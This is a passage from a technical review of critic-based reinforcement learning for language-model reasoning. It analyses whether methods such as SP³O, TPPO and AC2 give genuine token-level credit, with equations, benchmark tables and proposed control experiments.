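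It is unclear why fixed positions help. Their exact location seems to matter little, since placing them at 20%, 50% and 80% gave 44.65. Results varied noticeably between runs, but a gap of 8 or 9 points between fixed and random positions is large enough to need an explanation.

Fixed positions also introduce a bias. Whether a state enters the loss depends on the final length of the response, which is unknown when the policy reaches that state. A partial response of 900 tokens falls on one of the three main positions only if the finished response has about 1,000, 1,500 or 3,000 tokens. If short responses succeed more often than long ones, the critic learns the average reward for those lengths instead of the state's true value. SP³O's loss therefore doesn't guarantee correct values even with unlimited data, whereas PPO's ordinary loss does. The bias may be small in practice, because the critic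 generalizes between similar states from responses of different lengths.

A month later, *TPPO*, by an overlapping team, offered further evidence that training at every token isn't the main obstacle. It kept the loss at every token and changed how the critic builds up its predictions. With the same two base models but different training data, it beat PPO's average mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points.

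### The late position and repetition

Adding the fourth position, at 95% of a long response, raised the smaller model's score from 44.10 to 45.57 and reduced its repetition rate from 18.33% to 1.12%.

If training stops at 90% of a response, the critic never receives a target for the last tenth, which is 800 tokens in a response of 8,000. Its values there come entirely from generalization. Repetitive responses often end in this region because a policy stuck in a loop tends to keep generating tokens until it reaches the length limit.

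A critic's errors in this region could encourage loops. When a repetitive response fails, the correct value and advantage inside the loop are both close to 0. If the critic's value drifts to −0.2, every token in the loop gets an advantage of +0.2. Such errors cancel over enough samples at $\lambda=1$, but a loop contains the same few tokens hundreds of times, so within one batch the errors can add up to a large update in one direction. Li and colleagues didn't test this mechanism, and part of the difference in repetition could be chance.

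Ordinary PPO has no such gap, because its critic trains on the end of every response. The late position may therefore largely repair a problem that the sparse loss created. Without a repetition rate for ordinary PPO, it is impossible to tell whether SP³O reduced repetition overall.

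## Whether better critics give meaningful token-level credit (October 2026)

A critic provides token-level credit if each token in a response gets a learning signal that reflects how much it helped or hurt. Variation in the critic's values along the response isn't enough, because the values may vary in the wrong places. A better policy isn't proof either, since a critic can improve training just by supplying a good baseline.

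With $\lambda=1$, the advantage of token $t$ is $R-V_\phi(s_t)$. Subtracting the next token's advantage removes the reward:

$$\hat A_t-\hat A_{t+1}=V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t)$$

The advantages of two neighbouring tokens therefore differ by exactly the critic's change in value. Suppose a response that ends correctly takes a wrong turn that cuts its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2, then makes a correction that raises it to 0.9. With correct values, the wrong turn gets an advantage of +0.5, the correction +0.8 and the routine step after it +0.1. A critic that stays at 0.5 gives all three +0.5, so the update reinforces the wrong turn and the routine step as much as the correction.

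Over many responses, a policy can still learn which tokens help, because the wrong turn also appears in failed responses, where it is penalized. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) argues that critic-free methods assign credit through this kind of cancellation. It defines a token's value as the expected reward after writing that token minus the expected reward after an alternative. When GRPO updated repeatedly on one fixed batch, the gap in value between tokens it had made more likely and tokens it had made less likely kept growing. Since uniform advantages can produce this result, high benchmark scores are weak evidence that a critic assigns credit to individual tokens.

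### The direction of value changes

*TPPO*, the paper that introduced Tracking-Value PPO, tested more directly whether a critic's value rises and falls with the true chance of success. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with $\lambda=1$ and examined five checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 training prompts, and the researchers sampled 128 continuations from each of nine points in every response, spaced 10% of its length apart. They then checked whether the critic's value and the continuations' success rate moved in the same direction between neighbouring points.

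The ordinary PPO critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. The last figure looks slightly worse than guessing, which would give 50%, so the critic's predictions may have drifted systematically, for example by falling along responses whose true values were rising.

In one incorrect response, the policy correctly wrote that $\sin^2 x=0$ when $a=0$, then wrongly claimed that $x=0$ was the only solution. The sampled value fell by 0.992 across this claim, so the policy went from almost certain to succeed to almost certain to fail. The critic's value rose by 0.036. With correct values, the token that begins the claim would get an advantage of about −1, and the tokens after the claim would get about 0. If the critic predicted 0.5 before the claim, for example, the token that begins it would get −0.5 and each harmless token after it would get a larger penalty,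 about −0.536.

Sampling noise makes a perfect score impossible, because the sampled direction is sometimes wrong when the true change is small. But noise can't explain a score near 50%. If a true change is as large as the standard error of the sampled change, the sampled direction is right 84% of the time.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring errors in the values themselves. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained a critic on its responses, and tested it on about 5,000 intermediate states from 1,000 mathematics problems. On unseen data, the critic had an average error of 0.161, compared with 0.164 for the average reward of 40 responses to the same prompt. The two estimates were nearly identical for most states. The reference values came from only 20 continuations each, so noise inflated both errors.

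The partial responses did contain information that the critic missed. Chen and colleagues also estimated a state's value by averaging the rewards of responses that had reached the same numbers, which reduced the error to 0.136. This worked for mathematics but not for science questions, where few answers involve such intermediate numbers.

### Adding up changes in log-odds

Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) builds the critic's value from a sum of changes. The idea comes from applying Bayes' rule to each token. Write $V_t$ for the true value $V^\pi(s_t)$, with rewards of 0 or 1. After the policy writes $y_t$, the chances of success and failure are

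$$V_{t+1}=\frac{V_t\,P(y_t\mid s_t,R=1)}{P(y_t\mid s_t)},\qquad 1-V_{t+1}=\frac{(1-V_t)\,P(y_t\mid s_t,R=0)}{P(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}}=\log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t}+\log\frac{P(y_t\mid s_t,R=1)}{P(y_t\mid s_t,R=0)}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. Each token adds a term that depends on how much more often the policy produces that token at that point in responses that succeed than in responses that fail.

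Suppose the chance of success is 50%, and a certain token comes next in 30% of the responses that will succeed and 10% of those that will fail. If that token appears, the odds of success rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and the chance rises to 75%. If the chance had started at 10%, a token with the same ratio would have raised the odds from 1:9 to 1:3 and the chance to 25%. The changes in value are 0.25 and 0.15, but both tokens add $\log 3\approx1.1$ to the log-odds.

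TPPO's critic outputs one number $f_\phi(s_i)$ at each position, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum to a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$V_\phi(s_t)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}f_\phi(s_i)\Big)$$

It learns by cross-entropy from the final outcome, without labels for individual steps. The Bayesian identity doesn't guarantee that its outputs match the true ratios, as the paper acknowledges. The sum changes how the critic learns but not what it can represent, since any sequence of values strictly between 0 and 1 can be written this way.

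For a response of length $T$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output at position $i$ is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=i}^{T}\big(V_\phi(s_t)-R\big)$$

If the critic predicts 0.5 throughout a failed response, this gradient is 0.5 at the first position, 0.25 halfway through and nearly zero at the end. This pushes the early outputs down most, wherever the mistake was. The gradients of neighbouring outputs differ by at most $1/T$, so TPPO, like an ordinary critic, can locate a mistake only by comparing many responses.

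Summing per-token outputs makes it easy for the critic to shift the general level of its predictions. Raising every output by 0.001 adds 5 to the log-odds after 5,000 tokens, which is enough to move a prediction from 50% to above 99%.

Judging by the statistics in *TPPO*, its critic seems to work largely through such slow drift. Its first output averaged −0.027, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so it began by predicting about 49% for nearly every prompt. The later outputs had a standard deviation of 0.002. A steady output of 0.002 per token moves a prediction from 50% to 88% over 1,000 tokens, but a drop like the one in the $\sin^2 x$ example requires a change of about −11 in the log-odds, or more than 5,000 outputs of that size in the same direction. A few outputs could be much larger than the standard deviation, and the figures may not represent all of training. If they are typical,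 though, this critic can't follow most sharp changes.

### How much the direction improved

To compare three critics on equal terms, the researchers trained them with the policy fixed. The table shows the percentage of changes whose direction each critic got right.

| | All changes | Changes larger than one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic, squared error | 50.51 | 51.19 |
| Ordinary critic, cross-entropy | 50.70 | 51.14 |
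| TPPO's critic, cross-entropy | 52.71 | 53.94 |

The cumulative critic's 95% confidence intervals lie above 50%, so it learned something about direction. But it still got the direction wrong for 47% of changes, and for about 46% of the clearer ones.

The gap was wider when the policy and critic trained together. At the last four checkpoints, TPPO's critic was 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points more accurate than PPO's over all changes. Much of this gap came from PPO's critic getting worse. By the end, PPO's critic was 45.91% accurate and TPPO's led by 6 or 7 points, so TPPO's was only about 52 or 53% accurate. On AIME problems, TPPO's critic had a lower average error than PPO's at every position tested, although its error grew towards the end of the response, as it did for the critics in *VinePPO*.

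*TPPO* also reports a much larger improvement, of 15 to 20 points at the last four checkpoints, in how often its advantages have the same sign as a reference advantage, defined as the final reward minus the Monte Carlo value. This result is almost no evidence about token-level credit. TPPO's predictions always lie strictly between 0 and 1, so $R-V_\phi(s_t)$ is positive for every token of a correct response and negative for every token of a wrong one. A critic that always predicted 0.5 would get the same score on the same responses.

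TPPO's sign could differ from the reference sign only where all 128 continuations had the same outcome as the original response. The reference advantage there is exactly zero, which the test counts as a different sign. Scores therefore depend on how often the outcome was still undecided, and this could differ between the two critics because they were tested on responses from different policies. The share of intervals in which the sampled value changed is a rough measure of how often the outcome was undecided. The table gives TPPO's lead over PPO in both the score and this share, in percentage points.

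| Policy updates | Sign of the advantage | Intervals with a sampled change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 500 | 19.4 | 18.9 |

The columns match so closely that the difference between the responses probably explains nearly all the improvement. The paper's other measure, the cosine similarity between the two sets of advantages, rose by 0.05 to 0.12 at the last four checkpoints. This measure reflects the size of the critic's errors, but a better overall level would raise it even if the changes within each response were no more accurate.

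### A large gain from a small improvement

The policies improved far more than the direction test would suggest. These are average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| | Responses per prompt | PPO | GRPO | SPPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | 37.4 | – | 37.3 | 44.9 |
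| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 54.0 | – | 55.4 | 64.1 |

TPPO beat PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points with eight responses per prompt, and by 7.5 and 10.1 points with one response per prompt. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it beat PPO by 3.6 points but beat GRPO by less than one point.

A critic that is right 53% of the time could steer the policy well if training averaged its judgments over millions of tokens, but this requires a $\lambda$ below 1. The main experiments used $\lambda=1$, where the critic doesn't change the average gradient. In a side experiment, TPPO stayed ahead of PPO both with a policy $\lambda$ of 0.95 and with a $\lambda$ of 0 over segments of the response. That result is better evidence of useful value changes than the main scores, but it can't explain gains made at $\lambda=1$.

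The direction test may also understate the critic's accuracy, because it gives a change of 0.01 the same weight as one of 0.9. A critic that caught the few large changes would be more useful than its score suggests. But TPPO's accuracy was only slightly higher on the clearer changes, and its small outputs make large jumps unlikely. The paper doesn't report accuracy by the size of the change.

If uncertainty resolves evenly, even correct values at $\lambda=1$ help only about as much as doubling the number of responses. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, going from 256 to 1,024 responses per update improved GRPO by less than 2 points. Those runs used a different model and different benchmarks, but TPPO already trained on 256 responses per update in its eight-response runs, so less noise in the advantages seems unlikely to add 7 or 8 points by itself.

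A better prompt-level baseline doesn't explain the results any better. GRPO and SPPO both use prompt-level baselines, yet they scored within about a point of PPO on the two base models. TPPO's critic also seems to make almost the same initial prediction for every prompt, which makes it a poor baseline for the first tokens.

Steadier optimization is the most plausible explanation. TPPO had smaller policy gradients than PPO, and its policy explored for longer. Its critic can't predict impossible values, and Qi and colleagues had found that bounding the values stabilizes training. An ordinary critic with a sigmoid output and cross-entropy loss also beat plain PPO, though by less than TPPO did. TPPO deteriorated early when trained with squared error, even though it summed its outputs the same way, so the form of the critic doesn't guarantee good training.

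Some of the PPO runs went badly. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, PPO lowered a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 61.9% to 57.6%, while TPPO raised it to 73.1%. This benchmark accounted for almost half of TPPO's 7-point average gain on code.

Other changes to the critic have produced gains of a similar size. With 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and $\lambda=1$, SP³O gained 8 points over PPO, and the privileged critic in *Privy to the Foil* gained almost 7. The three methods differ so much that they seem more likely to have made training steadier than to have each found a separate way to assign token-level credit. This explanation does not account for why GRPO, which has no critic to destabilize it, did so much worse than TPPO on the Qwen models.

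### Separating the explanations

An experiment could remove only the part of the critic's estimate that depends on the individual response. One run would use TPPO's critic as usual. Another would replace the critic's value at token $t$ with the average of its values at token $t$ in the *other* seven responses to the same prompt, using the last available value for any response that had already ended. This baseline would still reflect the prompt's difficulty and any general drift with position, but not whether a mistake had just occurred in the response being scored. It would add no bias at $\lambda=1$, because the policy samples the eight responses independently.

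If both runs improved equally, the gain wouldn't come from the critic's judgment of individual responses. If the usual critic did better, a third run with Monte Carlo values would show how much more there was to gain. Each version would need several seeds, the same loss and starting critic, and a repeat with $\lambda$ below 1. Holding the critic's first prediction fixed wouldn't be a fair control, since in TPPO that prediction is near 49% for every prompt.

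A comparable test exists outside critic training. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) trained models on tasks with several rewards, such as writing database queries, and gave more weight to the tokens that seemed to decide each reward. The gain over the baseline method disappeared when the same weights were shuffled among the tokens of each response, which is good evidence that their positions mattered. Shuffling a critic's values would be a less clean test, because some values from later tokens would land on earlier ones and bias the gradient.

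S3AC needs the same kind of test. Shen and colleagues argue that with eight responses per prompt, the group average already provides a baseline, so the critic's added benefit comes from token-level advantages. They compared the critic's first value for each prompt with the average reward of separate responses, and the results support using it as a prompt-level baseline. For values within a response, they plot two examples: the one in which the value rises as the policy finds the requested term, and another in which it rises sharply after the policy calculates 0.1622 and matches it to the option 0.1614.

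Both examples show the critic reacting when an answer appears, which is easier to recognize than a subtle error halfway through a proof. With the $\alpha=1.5$ that S3AC uses, the critic does little to distinguish a decisive token from its neighbours, so S3AC's lead could come from a better baseline or from the other differences between the methods.

### Policies that learn from the critic's judgments

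The strongest evidence for critics comes from training that relies on their value estimates. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) restarts the policy from the middle of an earlier response and samples 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each. The critic, which is the same language model with a different prompt, gives each continuation's endpoint a value between 0 and 1. A continuation's advantage is its endpoint value minus the average of the 16, so most continuations don't need to reach a final reward.

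A critic that estimated only prompt difficulty would give all 16 endpoints the same value, and the policy would learn nothing from them. Success with this method, AC2, is therefore much better evidence that the critic assigns credit within a response than a high score at $\lambda=1$ is.

Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on olympiad proofs. With AC2, the model scored 20.6% on a set of 60 proof problems, compared with 18.5% with GRPO, and it passed GRPO's best score with 2.5 times less compute to generate text. AC2 uses the critic on a problem only after the critic's recent errors have been small and the policy has solved the problem at least once. About 70% of the sampled problems met these conditions by step 200, and AC2 still ran a quarter of those to the end as a check. A version without these checks also passed GRPO, by a small margin. The score began to fall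 when the researchers dropped the requirement that the critic be accurate on each problem.

The critic's advantages had a correlation of 0.39 with advantages based on the final rewards. This is better than it sounds, because if 10,000 tokens resolve a fifth of the remaining uncertainty, even a perfect critic would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with the outcome of a single continuation. However, some continuations finished within the limit, so both calculations used their actual reward, which raises the measured correlation.

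This credit applies to very large pieces of text. All 10,000 tokens of a continuation share one advantage, and a continuation can be longer than an entire response in TPPO's mathematics training. With pieces of 2,000 tokens, the score peaked at 16.6% and then fell to 13.6%. Shorter pieces change the chance of success less, so the critic's errors matter more.

An agent's response divides naturally into turns, each ending when a tool or environment replies. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that a critic's values varied more between turns than within turns in 94% of 2,048 attempts by a search agent. But the paper's figures describe only how the values change, which doesn't establish that they change in the right direction.

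*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (November 2026) did test this. At every step, a fixed policy proposed four actions, the researchers tried each in a copy of the environment, and the critic valued the resulting states. Taking the highest-valued action raised the success rate to 70.4%, compared with 54.4% for a single proposed action and 56.9% for a majority vote among the four.

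Yet the critic ordered only 57% of 195 pairs of actions correctly. Its accuracy was 53% when its two values were close and 71% in the quarter of pairs where they were furthest apart. In 12 pairs, all three continuations succeeded after one action and none succeeded after the other, and the critic ordered 11 of these pairs correctly. A critic with low average accuracy can therefore be very useful if it identifies the differences that matter most. But this critic was used to choose actions directly, and it judged the state after each complete action, which is much easier than assigning credit to single tokens in an unbroken chain of thought.
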